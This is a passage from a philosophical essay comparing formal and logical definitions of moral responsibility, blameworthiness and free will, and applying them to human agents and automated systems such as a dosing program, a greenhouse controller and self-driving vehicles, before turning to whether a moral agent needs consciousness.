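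Beckers also changes the other two conditions. He refines the NESS test so that an action counts as a cause only if some alternative would not have led to the outcome by the same route. He then asks what the agent believed. An agent that caused an outcome is responsible for it if the agent thought that some alternative either

- would have made the outcome less likely, or
- would have left it equally likely but made the agent less likely to be its cause.

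Beckers's definition gives different results for Ruth than Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness. If drug A killed a patient whom drug B would have spared, Ruth is responsible for the death. Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, which would be at least 0.15 here because it does not adjust for cost. If the patient survives, Ruth's degree of responsibility for a death is 0 because no one died.

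### Where the definitions disagree

Beckers gives an example in which lowering the chance of a disaster and lowering the chance of causing it require opposite choices. Two assassins each control a switch connected to a bomb. One detonator fires if only the first switch is on, another fires if only the second is on, and a third fires whenever the first is on. The bomb therefore explodes if either switch is on. The second assassin thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the first will turn on his switch.

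| The second assassin's choice | Chance that the bomb explodes | Chance that this choice is a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the switch on | 1 | 0.4 |
| Leave the switch off | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the person controlling the second switch turns it on, he causes the explosion only when the first switch is off. If he leaves it off while the first switch is on, two detonators work, one of them only because the second switch is off. All the definitions of causation that Beckers compares count leaving the second switch off as a cause of the explosion in that case.

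The second assassin turns his switch on, the first leaves his off, and the bomb explodes. By Braham and van Hees's standard, the second assassin isn't responsible, because he chose the action that was less likely to be a cause. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's standard, his degree of blameworthiness is 0.4 if the two choices have the same cost, because he raised the probability of the explosion from 0.6 to 1. Beckers agrees with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, and this seems right, because someone who makes an explosion certain can't excuse himself by pointing out that his inaction might have set off a spare detonator.

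Another case favours Braham and van Hees. Two snipers shoot a victim at the same moment, each certain that the other will shoot. Neither made the death more likely, so each has a degree of blameworthiness of 0. Beckers finds it unacceptable that nobody should be responsible, so he added the second of his two tests, which each sniper meets because he could have avoided causing the death without making it more likely.

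Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept a degree of 0 when an outcome is certain, but they think such certainty is unreasonable in realistic cases. This reply works better for people than for programs. Suppose two copies of a deterministic dosing program receive the same faulty prescription, and each sends a lethal dose to the same patient through a separate line. Each copy could correctly assign probability 1 to what the other will do. The disagreement between the definitions is mostly theoretical for snipers, but it could matter for a hospital that runs the same program on every pump.

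Beckers's definition has its own difficulty, which goes back to an example in his 2019 talk, *Formalizing the Causal Conditions for Moral Responsibility*. Jones injects a hospital patient with a drug that he knows will set off a fatal allergy, but he doesn't know that the patient was about to die of a disease anyway. Under definitions based on whether the outcome depended on the action, including Halpern and Pearl's, the injection did not cause the death. But if the disease would not have killed the patient and a gunman would have shot him had Jones not injected him, the injection counts as a cause under Halpern and Pearl's definition. The two models differ only by an extra variable for the gunman's shot. Beckers objected that this difference should not reverse a judgement about Jones, yet his own 2023 definition, applied strictly, seems to reverse it in the same way.

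### The nurse and the dosing program

Now suppose a dosing program chooses drug A for Ruth's patient. If it has the same options, probabilities and costs as Ruth, its degree of blameworthiness is also 0.12, because the formula has no term for whether the agent is a nurse or a program. But someone has to supply the numbers, and the table shows how the result changes with them when *N* is 10.

| Agent and assumptions | Extra risk of drug A | Extra cost of drug B | Degree of blameworthiness |
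|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, with the correct risks | 0.15 | 2 | 0.12 |
| Ruth, who thinks both drugs carry a 5% risk | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The program, with the correct risks and the hospital's costs | 0.15 | 2 | 0.12 |
| The program, with the correct risks and no costs | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| The program, with an old table that lists both risks as 5% | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The program, with a cost of 9 set by its designer | 0.15 | 9 | 0.015 |

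Ruth might think both drugs carry a 5 per cent risk because she threw away a safety bulletin without reading it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a doctor who does much the same, and a driver who has been drinking and thinks an accident is unlikely. In such cases, they would use the probabilities the agent should have had, which makes Ruth's degree 0.12 after all.

It is less clear what the program should have believed. We can treat the figures in its table as its beliefs, though whether it believes anything is a further question. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) describes two standards for assigning responsibility. One requires actual knowledge of the facts, and the other expects an agent to understand and avoid reasonably foreseeable consequences. The program is fully excused under the first standard because its table was old. To apply the second, we have to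 decide what was foreseeable for a program.

We could do this without mentioning the kind of agent by using the probabilities the agent would have had if it had consulted the information within its reach. If the program could have searched a database containing the new figures, its degree is 0.12. If the hospital never passed them on, the degree is 0, as it would be for a nurse whose manager never shared the bulletin.

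The difficulty lies in the phrase "within its reach". Ruth could have read the bulletin that morning without any change to herself, but a program not written to check for updates could have checked only if somebody had rewritten it. If we count that as within its reach, we seem to be describing what its designer should have done. In 2023, Beckers avoids this problem by using the agent's own probabilities, but that also excuses Ruth for throwing the bulletin away. In his 2019 talk, he set such cases aside and listed models of a "reasonable" agent as future work.

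Costs are even harder to assign. Drug B means a tiring walk and interrupted sleep for Ruth. It may cost the hospital money, but the cost to the program is unclear. If that cost is zero, the program's degree of blameworthiness is 0.15, higher than Ruth's because its cost is lower. That could be right, since only a tired agent can be excused for tiredness. If we use the hospital's costs instead, the program is excused on the basis of someone else's expense, and in fairness we should add the same expense to Ruth's costs.

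The designer could also write a large penalty for drug B into the program's objective. A penalty of 9 units would lower the program's degree to 0.015, although the patient would be in just as much danger. Ruth's degree would also fall to 0.015 if she were so lazy that the walk lowered her utility by 9 units. To correct this flaw, we would have to use a reasonable agent's utilities instead. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect people to disagree about what a reasonable person's probabilities and utilities are, and there is even less agreement about a reasonable program's.

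The list of options causes less trouble. Suppose Ruth could also have phoned a pharmacist, who would have found a treatment with a 1 per cent risk at an extra cost of 3 units. Her degree rises to 0.19 × 0.7 = 0.133. If the program had no way to ask for help, its degree with the hospital's costs is still 0.12. The two degrees then differ because Ruth and the program had different options, and a program that could call the pharmacist would have the same degree as Ruth.

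### Dividing responsibility within a team

Ruth and the program may also work together, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula can give odd results for groups. Suppose a fish stock collapses if enough fishermen overfish. If each fisherman reasonably expects the others to overfish whatever he does, each has a low degree of blameworthiness, although the group's degree is close to 1.

Recent work has concentrated on groups of agents. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes several extensions of formal work on responsibility to systems that change by chance and to agents that make decisions together. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, consider two self-driving vehicles approaching a junction in snow. The first has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop if it brakes, and the second has a 0.6 chance if it brakes.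 They crash if neither stops. In the example, neither vehicle brakes, so a crash is certain.

Mu and Najib first calculate how likely a crash would be if some vehicles kept to what they did and the others did their best to prevent it. If both do their best, the probability is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If only the first fails to brake, it is 0.6, and if only the second fails to brake, it is 0.2. They then use the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages how much each member adds to the total over every order in which the members could join. The shares are

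- first vehicle: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- second vehicle: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The first vehicle has the larger share because it had the better chance of stopping. The shares add up to 0.88, the part of the risk the vehicles could have removed.

If a human drove the first vehicle, her share would be 0.64 as long as her brakes were equally good. The calculation avoids the difficulties with Ruth and the program because it leaves out what the agents believed and what they would have given up by braking. The driver's share would be the same if she hadn't seen the other vehicle or was rushing a child to hospital. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility, though they hope their method will contribute to that work.

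### Whether these are only values to fill in

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say their definition allows us to use whatever probabilities we consider most appropriate. On this view, needing a program's costs as an input is no more a problem for the formula than needing an interest rate is for the compound interest formula. The formula also helps people see what they disagree about. If one person puts the program's degree at 0.12 and another at 0.15, they can work out that they disagree about the program's costs and not about the danger of drug A.

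The formula also rules out some verdicts, for nurses and programs alike. Once we settle on the risks, Ruth's degree cannot exceed 0.15, whatever value we give *N*. An agent is never blameworthy for an outcome it had no chance of affecting, and giving drug B is never blameworthy compared with giving drug A.

But within these limits, we can get almost any result. Ruth's degree is close to 0 with *N* just above 2 and no cost for drug A, and close to 0.15 with a very large *N*. Someone who has already decided to excuse her can pick an *N* that does so. Braham and van Hees say that there is no normatively neutral way to judge responsibility, because even deciding whose actions to include in the model depends on prior moral expectations. They add that modellers can still justify their choices.

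A modeller could justify these values by matching them to the judgements people ordinarily make. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which a human and an AI system both intended a harm. Participants attributed more causal responsibility to the human, even when the human was further from the outcome in the chain of events. Fitting these answers might require different values for humans and machines. We can't determine from the equations whether the answers reflect a prejudice or whether participants noticed something about the human that the description left out.

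The comparison with an interest rate works fairly well for probabilities, because we can ask what information any agent had and how it could have got more. It works less well for costs. The walk is a cost to Ruth because her night can go badly. A penalty in the program's objective has the same place in the formula, but we can treat it as an excuse only if we first decide that the program has something to lose.

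## Choice and freedom in logics of action

The simplest logics of action describe which outcomes an agent's choice guarantees and which it leaves open. They include neither losses nor probabilities, so using them doesn't require deciding what a program has to lose. The best known is stit logic, developed by the philosopher Nuel Belnap and others and named after the phrase "sees to it that".

### Moments, histories and choices

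Stit logic represents time as a tree. Each point in the tree is a moment, which has one past but may have several futures. A history is a complete path through the tree, representing one way the world could go. "It will snow tomorrow" may be true on one history and false on another that passes through the same moment, so logicians evaluate a statement at a moment and a history together.

An agent chooses a set of histories, and rarely a single one, because the future also depends on others. Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, divides the histories through a moment into sets, one for each action open to the agent, so that every history is in exactly one set. An agent can't yet choose between two histories that only separate later. Agents also choose independently, so every combination of their choices fits at least one history.

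Suppose Ines looks after seedlings in a greenhouse where a program controls the heater. At dusk Ines shuts the door or leaves it open, and at the same moment the program turns the heater on or leaves it off. Four histories pass through that moment.

| | Heater on | Heater off |
|---|---|---|
| Door shut | *h*1 | *h*2 |
| Door open | *h*3 | *h*4 |

Ines chooses between {*h*1, *h*2} and {*h*3, *h*4}, and the program chooses between {*h*1, *h*3} and {*h*2, *h*4}. The night is cold, so the seedlings survive only if the door is shut and the heater is on, which happens only on *h*1.

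An agent sees to it that *p*, on a given history, if

- *p* is true on every history in the set the agent has chosen, and
- *p* is false on at least one history through that moment.

The second condition excludes outcomes that will happen whatever anyone does, such as the sun rising. In symbols, the two conditions are [*a*]*p* and ¬□*p*, where □*p* means that *p* is already settled.

Let *p* be "the seedlings freeze". On *h*3, Ines leaves the door open while the heater is on. The seedlings freeze on both histories in her set and survive on *h*1, so she sees to it that *p*. The program doesn't, because its set includes *h*1. On *h*2 the program sees to it that *p* and Ines doesn't, and on *h*4 each does. On *h*1 the seedlings survive, but neither agent alone sees to that, because the other could have made them freeze. The calculation is the same whichever of the two is a person.

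### Knowledge and intention

Ines may not have known that frost was coming, or she may have wanted the seedlings to die so that she could claim the insurance. Ramírez Abarca distinguishes these cases using three categories that the logician Jan Broersen based on the law's grades of guilty mind. Ines is causally responsible if she brought about the damage, informationally responsible if she did so knowingly, and motivationally responsible if she also intended it. Each category has an active form for contributions and a passive form for omissions.

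The logic has an operator for each mental state. Ines knows *p* if *p* is true in every situation she can't tell apart from the actual one. She can't tell apart the histories within her own choice, so unless her choice guarantees that the seedlings will freeze, she doesn't know that they will. Her intentions are sets of situations, and she intends *p* if *p* is true throughout one of those sets. Any two of these sets must overlap, so no two of her intentions contradict each other.

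Ramírez Abarca also assigns a value to each history to define what an agent ought to do. An agent objectively ought to do whatever all its best actions have in common, given the facts. What it subjectively ought to do depends on which actions are best based on what it can tell.

The knowledge operator suits the program well, since an engineer can check which situations give it the same sensor readings. Intentions are harder to assign, because the logic takes them as given. For Ines, we could look for evidence such as an insurance claim filled in the day before. For the program, a modeller could enter the designer's target temperature as its intention, or enter no intention. With no intention entered, the program can never be motivationally responsible, although no definition excludes programs.

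### Guaranteeing harm and failing to prevent it

*Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) defines a group as blameworthy for an outcome if the outcome happened and the group knew how to prevent it, no matter what everyone else did. A group can be a single agent.

If we leave knowledge aside, this definition and the stit definition give opposite answers about the greenhouse. Suppose Ines leaves the door open and the program leaves the heater off. On the cold night, Ines couldn't have saved the seedlings by shutting the door, because the heater was off, and the program couldn't have saved them either. On a milder night, when either a shut door or a running heater would have been enough, each could have saved the seedlings, but neither choice guaranteed the damage.

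| Both fail to act | Does each see to the damage? | Could each have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cold night, both precautions needed | Yes | No |
| Mild night, either precaution enough | No | Yes |

On the cold night Ines says that the heater was off anyway, and on the mild night she says that the heater could have saved the seedlings. Most of us would reject both excuses, but each definition accepts one of them, which is a good reason to use both definitions. Naumov and Tao's definition does hold the pair blameworthy on the cold night, since together they could have shut the door and turned on the heater.

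A traffic case shows how the knowledge requirement affects blame. A self-driving truck's brakes fail as it approaches a junction, and it broadcasts its speed by radio. A woman driving a car towards the same junction sees the truck's flashing lights but doesn't receive the broadcast. She knows that either slowing down or accelerating will prevent a collision, but not which. She slows down, and they collide. Naumov and Tao don't count her as blameworthy, because she didn't know how to prevent the collision, although she had a way to do so. A self-driving car that received the broadcast and slowed down would be blameworthy, because it would have known that accelerating would prevent the collision. The verdicts on the human and the machine differ because of knowledge that either could have had, as a neutral model requires.

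The definition is less convincing for groups, because it counts a group as knowing whatever its members could work out by pooling their information, even if they can't communicate. Ines and the program could be blameworthy together because she had seen the forecast and the program had measured the soil, though they had no way to share this information.

### Decisions made in turn

Ines and the program acted at the same moment, but in many decisions agents act in turn. Shi and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility in Multi-Step Decision Schemes*, model these decisions as games in which one agent moves at a time and every agent knows the earlier moves. For them, an agent is anything that has agency and can affect the outcome, including humans, animals and AI systems.

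Their main example is the case of Barry Beach, whom a Montana court sentenced to 100 years in prison in 1984 for murder. In 2014 his lawyer petitioned for clemency. A state board could deny the petition or recommend it to the governor, who could then grant or refuse it.

Shi and Naumov say that an agent is counterfactually responsible for an outcome if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. Their definition of responsibility for seeing to an outcome is stricter than the single-moment definition. It requires that the agent could guarantee the outcome from the start, kept that ability throughout, and made the move that removed the last alternative.

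| What happens | Counterfactually responsible | Responsible for seeing to it |
|---|---|---|
| The board denies clemency and Beach stays in prison | Nobody | The board |
| The board recommends it, the governor refuses, and Beach stays in prison | The governor | The governor |
| Both support it and Beach goes free | The board and the governor | Nobody |

They require more than the final move because of cases where, for example, a doctor has a cure that is certain to work but leaves a dying patient untreated for six days. On the seventh day she gives the treatment, which removes the last possibility of death. She deserves no praise for guaranteeing the recovery, because the patient could have died on any of the first six days.

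Shi and Naumov prove that, in their logical language, neither kind of responsibility can be defined in terms of the other. They also prove that in any two-agent game, at least one agent is responsible in one of these ways for every outcome that was not inevitable.

Suppose *p* came true in a game between *a* and *b*, and *b* made the move that made *p* unavoidable. If *b* could guarantee *p* at every point in the game, *b* is responsible for seeing to it. Otherwise, at some point *b* couldn't guarantee *p*. In a finite game of this kind, if one of two agents can't force an outcome, the other can prevent it. So *a* could have prevented *p* at that point and is counterfactually responsible for it.

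The proof fails with three agents. In an example from *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026), all three vote to kill a cat. None could have saved it alone, and none is responsible for seeing to its death.

Voting in turn doesn't remove the problem. Suppose two votes are enough to kill the cat, and the first two agents vote to kill. The first couldn't have saved the cat, since the others might have outvoted her. The second couldn't have saved it either, since the third might have voted to kill. By the third agent's turn, it was too late. The second agent did remove the cat's last chance, but she couldn't have guaranteed its death from the start, so nobody is responsible by Shi and Naumov's definitions.

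Their solution is higher-order responsibility, or responsibility for facts about who is responsible. If a negligent guard lets a prisoner escape and the prisoner murders someone, the prisoner is responsible for the murder, and the guard is responsible for the fact that the prisoner is responsible. In the vote, the second agent could have voted to save the cat. The third agent would then have decided the outcome, and would have been responsible if the cat died. The second agent is therefore responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for the death.

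Shi and Naumov prove that a high enough order of responsibility always closes the gap if every agent knows the earlier moves. When agents don't know them, gaps may remain at every order. Even where the result holds, it offers limited reassurance, because being responsible for a gap is different from being responsible for the harm itself, such as a cat's death.

An outcome can also have too many responsible agents, which is called diffusion of responsibility. Suppose the US Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. Congress and the President could each have made the bill law, so both are counterfactually responsible for its failure and each can blame the other. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) proves that when agents act in turn, a procedure can rule out diffusion only if some agent always gains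 the power to decide the outcome alone. With two agents, one of them must have that power from the start.

A majority vote by paper ballot avoids both diffusion and dictators. But with three or more voters, it avoids diffusion because no single voter can guarantee or prevent any outcome, and nobody was responsible for the cat's death for the same reason.

Changing the order of decisions sometimes helps to assign responsibility. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes a dance team that must present a woman and a man in the same colour. Ann, Bob and Charles each have red, white and blue costumes. If they choose independently, none of them can prevent disqualification. If Ann chooses first, Bob and Charles can each match her, so both are responsible for a failure. If Ann chooses last, she alone is responsible.

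Finding a suitable order is much harder for a large team. Jiang and Naumov show that when a formula specifies which combinations of actions are acceptable, checking that a procedure never leads to diffusion is Π₂-complete, and checking that it never leaves a gap is Π₃-complete. Computer scientists expect no fast general method for either kind of problem. Surprisingly, checking for both at once is only Π₂-complete. These results apply equally to committees of people, networks of programs and mixtures of the two.

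### Whether a deterministic program has alternatives

All these definitions assume that agents have more than one option. Shi and Naumov say that a responsible agent needs "free will", and they build it into the tree by letting each agent control the next branch on its turn. Someone who doubts that a program could have done otherwise will therefore object to the tree itself.

Suppose the greenhouse program turns on the heater whenever its sensor reads below 3 degrees. Tonight the sensor is next to a warm pipe and reads 4. Given the rule and the reading, the program can't turn on the heater, so *h*1 and *h*3 were never possible. On the cold night, the seedlings freeze on both remaining histories, so the damage was already settled and the program doesn't see to it.

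Ines doesn't see to it either. She left the door open, but shutting it would have made no difference. If the state of her brain also determined what she would do, only *h*4 would remain, and nobody would ever see to anything. The objection from freedom therefore applies to a deterministic human as much as to a deterministic program, as long as we describe both at the same level.

Floridi and Sanders's reply depends on the level of abstraction. In passages from their 2004 paper quoted in *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2024), they argue that artificial agents are already free in the sense of being non-deterministic. They say that such agents would have acted differently if they had chosen differently, and that they could have chosen differently because they have information and meet the three criteria for agency. To someone who can't see the sensor reading, the heater might come on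 or stay off, so all four histories are possible again.

But the observer's ignorance doesn't give the program any power to turn on the heater. If non-determinism at some level is enough for freedom, then hiding the sensor reading from the observer makes the program free.

List offers a better version of the reply. He says that an agent has free will if it acts on something like beliefs and desires, has alternatives to choose from, and controls its actions through those beliefs and desires. Which actions are possible for an agent depends on whether we hold fixed its complete physical state or only its beliefs and goals. A complete physical state may allow only one action, while the same beliefs and goals fit many physical states that lead to different actions. To explain a vote as a choice, political scientists have to assume that the voter could have chosen another party. For List, such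 alternatives are real if our best explanation of the behaviour requires them.

This test doesn't depend on what an observer knows. The rule and the sensor reading explain everything the greenhouse program does, so we have no reason to credit it with options. We might have reason to do so for a program that compares plans and revises them.

A difficulty remains if an agent's beliefs and goals leave only one action that makes sense. List discusses Martin Luther, who supposedly said that he could "do no other" than stand by his criticism of the Church. List thinks that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do. This seems right about Luther. A designer could say the same about a program and its objective, but it is less clear what it would mean for a program to be unprepared to abandon its objective.

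Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, applies List's three conditions to agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and the ability to act. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he examined two such agents, one of which plays the video game Minecraft, and found that both met all three conditions. The Debrief quotes him as saying that we have to assume free will to understand the latest agents and predict their behaviour. He calls this "functional free will".

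The strength of this conclusion depends on why we have to make the assumption. A player watching the Minecraft agent may have no other way to predict it, just as Ines can't predict a heater whose sensor she can't see. Martela's case is stronger if an engineer with the full logs would also need to describe the agent as choosing between plans.

### Frankfurt's cases

Responsibility may not require alternatives, as the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969. In his best-known example, Black wants Jones to do something and is ready to force him, but would rather not reveal himself. He watches Jones and will step in only if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons and does it, so Black never interferes. Jones couldn't have avoided doing it, yet he seems just as responsible as if Black hadn't been there.

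Logicians often cite Frankfurt for the view he argued against. Jiang and Naumov credit him with defining responsibility by the principle that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise, but he stated that principle in order to reject it. His example is a problem for both kinds of definition in this section. Jones does the deed on every branch of the tree, so the deed was already settled and Jones had no way to prevent it. Jones's degree of blameworthiness in a causal model would also be 0.

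A defender of these logics can describe the outcome more precisely as "Jones does it without Black's interference." This is true on one branch and false on another, so Jones may see to it. But on the branch where it is false, Black steps in before Jones has decided anything. Philosophers still dispute whether merely beginning to decide differently is enough of an alternative.

We can construct the same case for a program. Suppose a planning program leaves a greenhouse heater off, and a backup controller would have overruled any attempt to turn it on. Jones and the program both lacked alternatives, so that doesn't distinguish them. If we hold Jones responsible because he acted for his own reasons, we should ask whether the program also had reasons of its own.

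### Sampling and authorship

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models fail this kind of test. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software around the model then picks one, either by always taking the most probable token or by drawing one at random, so that the same prompt can get different answers. If open alternatives were enough for freedom, a user could make a model free by changing this setting. Keshet says that randomness adds indeterminacy but doesn't make the model the author of what it produces.

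The same question arises in stit models. Shi and Naumov suggest adding an agent called Nature to make the random moves when chance affects an outcome. Someone who models a chatbot as a tree has to decide whether each random draw is the chatbot's choice or Nature's. If all the draws are Nature's, as Keshet's argument implies, the chatbot never chooses anything.

Keshet argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to an action. Such an agent must have states that mean something to it and be able to regard its actions as its own. He thinks language models meet neither condition. A model may say that people ought to keep promises and later justify breaking them, without treating either statement as binding. He holds the same view of models that compare several lines of reasoning before answering, because they select by likelihood, consistency or a score that someone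 else defined.

Keshet agrees with compatibilists that a deterministic agent can be free, so his disagreement with Martela is about what counts as evidence. For Martela, it matters whether we have to treat a system as choosing in order to understand it. Keshet replies to such arguments that a way of predicting a system can be useful even if the system's states mean nothing to it.

The part of Keshet's case that relies on how models work is weaker. He says training teaches a model to predict existing text and never uses the model's own samples. That is true of the first stage of training, but developers now commonly add reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers among its own samples. This makes its output depend on results, though it doesn't show that the model recognises reasons. Keshet also says a mapping from inputs to probabilities fully characterises what a model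 does. But a complete physical description of Ines might characterise her just as fully, and we wouldn't conclude that her promises meant nothing to her.

Keshet needs a separate reason to treat the model differently, and his reason is that it has no contact with the things its words refer to. A model trained only on text relates words to other words, and he cites studies in which models that also process images or sound often make little use of the images or sound. Better use of cameras and microphones could overcome that weakness, but sensors can't be enough for Keshet, because one of his own examples is a thermometer, which responds to the temperature although its reading means nothing to it.

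## Whether a moral agent needs a mind

Many philosophers would say about every existing machine what Keshet says about the thermometer, and some conclude that a machine without a mind can't be a moral agent. "Mind" means several things here, and a neutral model could include one without another.

Suppose Leila, a care assistant, is lifting an old man, Arthur, out of bed. He cries out because his hip hurts, and she lowers him again. In the next room, a robotic hoist detects a similar cry and lowers its patient. Leila has intentional states, since she believes Arthur is in pain and wants it to stop. She is conscious, meaning there is something it is like to be her, and she knows what pain feels like. She also has moral understanding, because she can see why hurting him for no reason would be wrong.

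Consciousness can be separate from understanding and belief. A newborn baby is conscious but doesn't understand right and wrong. Semler (2025) points out in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that a woman can believe Switzerland is a country, and act on that belief by packing her passport for Zurich, without the belief feeling like anything.

### From accountability to consciousness

One argument for requiring consciousness starts from responsibility. Himma (2009), in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, argues roughly as follows:

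1. A moral agent is accountable for its behaviour under moral standards.
2. Something is accountable only if it can choose its acts freely and knows right from wrong.
3. Only a conscious being can meet these conditions.
4. Therefore every moral agent is conscious.

Himma uses "accountable" to mean morally responsible. Floridi and Sanders use it for anything that is the source of a good or bad action, so they would reject the first premise as he intends it.

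To choose freely, an agent must at least be the direct cause of what it does. If someone injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, the man hasn't freely chosen to lash out. To know right from wrong, an agent has to understand concepts such as "wrong", grasp basic principles such as the one against deliberately harming people, notice when a principle applies to the facts, and apply it correctly in clear cases.

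Himma calls an agent natural or artificial according to how it came to exist, and he allows that a sophisticated computer could be an artificial agent if it met the criteria for agency. His account of moral agency therefore applies the same criteria to humans and machines, although it would exclude any machine that isn't conscious.

The third premise most needs support. Himma admits that neither condition mentions consciousness, but he thinks both presuppose it because, in his view, praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel things like pride and shame. Scolding the hoist would be silly, but that doesn't show that a thing without feelings couldn't choose or understand. Semler grants that praise meant to make an agent happy would be out of place if the agent felt nothing, but she thinks the agent could still deserve credit for doing the right thing for the right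 reason. Defending the third premise therefore requires an argument that choice or moral understanding itself depends on consciousness.

### Beliefs and aims without feelings

Other critics object that machines have no intentional states. If the hoist neither believes nor wants anything, they say, it can't act morally or immorally. Floridi and Sanders reply again that nobody has guaranteed access to what goes on inside another agent. They add that intentional states matter only to responsibility, and that these critics confuse identifying a moral agent with evaluating a responsible one.

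The point about access is weaker than it looks, because we can't see Leila's beliefs either. We attribute them to her because they explain what she does, such as asking Arthur about his hip and trying again from the other side. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, defines intentional agents in a way that fits this practice. An intentional agent has some states that represent how things are and others that represent how it would like them to be, and it can act on its surroundings accordingly.

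List compares this definition with a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Something passes if we can usefully predict much of its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals. A volcano fails, because crediting it with goals doesn't help anyone predict it. The hoist is a doubtful case, since we can predict it well enough by knowing that it stops when it detects a cry. A machine that planned each lift around the patient's injuries and changed the plan when the patient complained would be a better candidate.

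If List is right, a modeller can record an agent's beliefs and aims without examining its internal workings, and some machines have beliefs and aims. Semler adds that none of the most popular theories of belief requires consciousness, whether they define a belief by what it represents, by the behaviour it makes sense of, or by its causes and effects. Some theories define desire by pleasure, but any pleasure that satisfying a desire causes seems to be separate from the desire. For example, a teacher may want a marker so that she can write on the whiteboard, and feel nothing in particular about the marker.

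Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, rejects the other part of the reply, that we can identify a moral agent without evaluating it. She argues that being a moral agent just means being responsible for one's moral actions. This is partly a dispute about a word, since Floridi and Sanders apply "moral agent" to a search-and-rescue dog that nobody holds responsible for anything. But her criticism also matters in practice. Ruth gave her patient the riskier drug to save herself trouble, while Victor gave it because he wanted his patient dead. Their actions and the results were the same, so the two are indistinguishable in a model without intentional states. Most of us would consider the difference important in judging them as moral agents.

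The omission of intentional states is also the easiest to fix, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention already distinguishes Ruth from Victor without relying on the fact that they are human.

### Véliz's moral zombies

Philosophers of mind use the word "zombie" for an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human and behaves like one, but has no experiences. Véliz asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. It could give to charity or betray a friend, but it would never feel pleasure, pain, sympathy or guilt. She says that being able to do good and harm isn't enough to make it a moral agent, because a hurricane can do harm too. She thinks algorithms already partly resemble zombies, because they help decide whom companies hire and whom courts jail without feeling anything.

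Véliz argues that a reason for a moral agent is something that matters to it, and that nothing matters to a being that can't feel. Suppose a zombie is standing on a woman's foot and steps off when she says it hurts. Since the zombie has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it is really responding to the woman's reason. Such a being's values would only be items on a list with numbers for their importance.

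Véliz also argues that algorithms can't question their goals. In the United States, some for-profit colleges have found students with algorithms that pick out people in poor areas who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. Such an algorithm can't wonder whether it is right to prey on them, or resign and take up more ethical work. This is a fair criticism of the algorithm, but it is separate from her argument about feeling. She still needs that argument to exclude zombies from moral agency, because a zombie behaves exactly as a human would and so could resign in protest.

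The same is true of her claim that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it reasons, only program it differently. That fits the advertising algorithm, but programs built on language models often change their answers when a user gives them a reason in ordinary words. Véliz could reply that the words are just more input and that the program doesn't feel their force, but that reply again depends on the program's lack of feeling.

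According to Semler, a being without feelings could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, how pain affects what they do, and that causing pain is bad. It would lack only the knowledge of what pain feels like. She thinks we can do without that knowledge in other cases. For example, we understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we can't imagine how its suffering feels.

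Véliz accepts that a person who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, because she thinks some sense of what pleasure and pain are like is enough. Semler asks why such limited experience should be both necessary and sufficient. If Leila has only ever had toothache, she has to infer most of what Arthur's hip pain is like from what he tells her, and a zombie could make the same inference.

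A defender of Véliz might draw an analogy with colour vision. Someone who has seen many blues can probably imagine a missing shade, but someone blind from birth can't, however much she reads about light. This is a good reply if morality requires Leila to imagine the pain. But Semler thinks even the blind person has the concept of red, and that what matters morally is knowing that someone is hurt and how badly.

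Both writers discuss psychopaths, who reason well but feel no remorse or sympathy. Véliz takes them as evidence that intelligence without moral emotions isn't enough to appreciate morality. Semler replies that psychopaths may simply be bad moral agents, or that their failings may come from poor self-control. The example also doesn't fit Véliz's own standard well, because psychopaths feel pleasure and pain, and she says that acquaintance with these is enough. If they still can't appreciate morality, then something more is necessary, and we can learn little from their case about a being that feels nothing.

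Véliz and Semler also disagree about motivation. Véliz follows David Hume, who held that beliefs without passions don't move us to act morally. Semler answers that an agent without consciousness could still desire that other people do well, and that people sometimes do the right thing without expecting to feel better for it. Leila may feel only tiredness when she turns a patient at five in the morning, but feelings she has had at other times may have made her the kind of person who does it anyway. Semler concedes that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim that such a being is possible is partly speculative. She concludes that her opponents now have to say which capacity necessary for moral agency depends on feeling.

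### Understanding a situation

Bernd Carsten Stahl's case against machine moral agency starts from meaning rather than consciousness. Stahl (2004), in *Information, Ethics, and Computers*, defines information as data with meaning. He argues that an agent needs information to act morally and that computers process only data. He considers theories on which moral statements are true or false, since these give computers a favourable setting. A computer might add up benefits for a utilitarian faster than any person could, or check for a Kantian whether everyone could follow a rule. But he says good results aren't enough for moral agency, because otherwise a working water tap would be moral.

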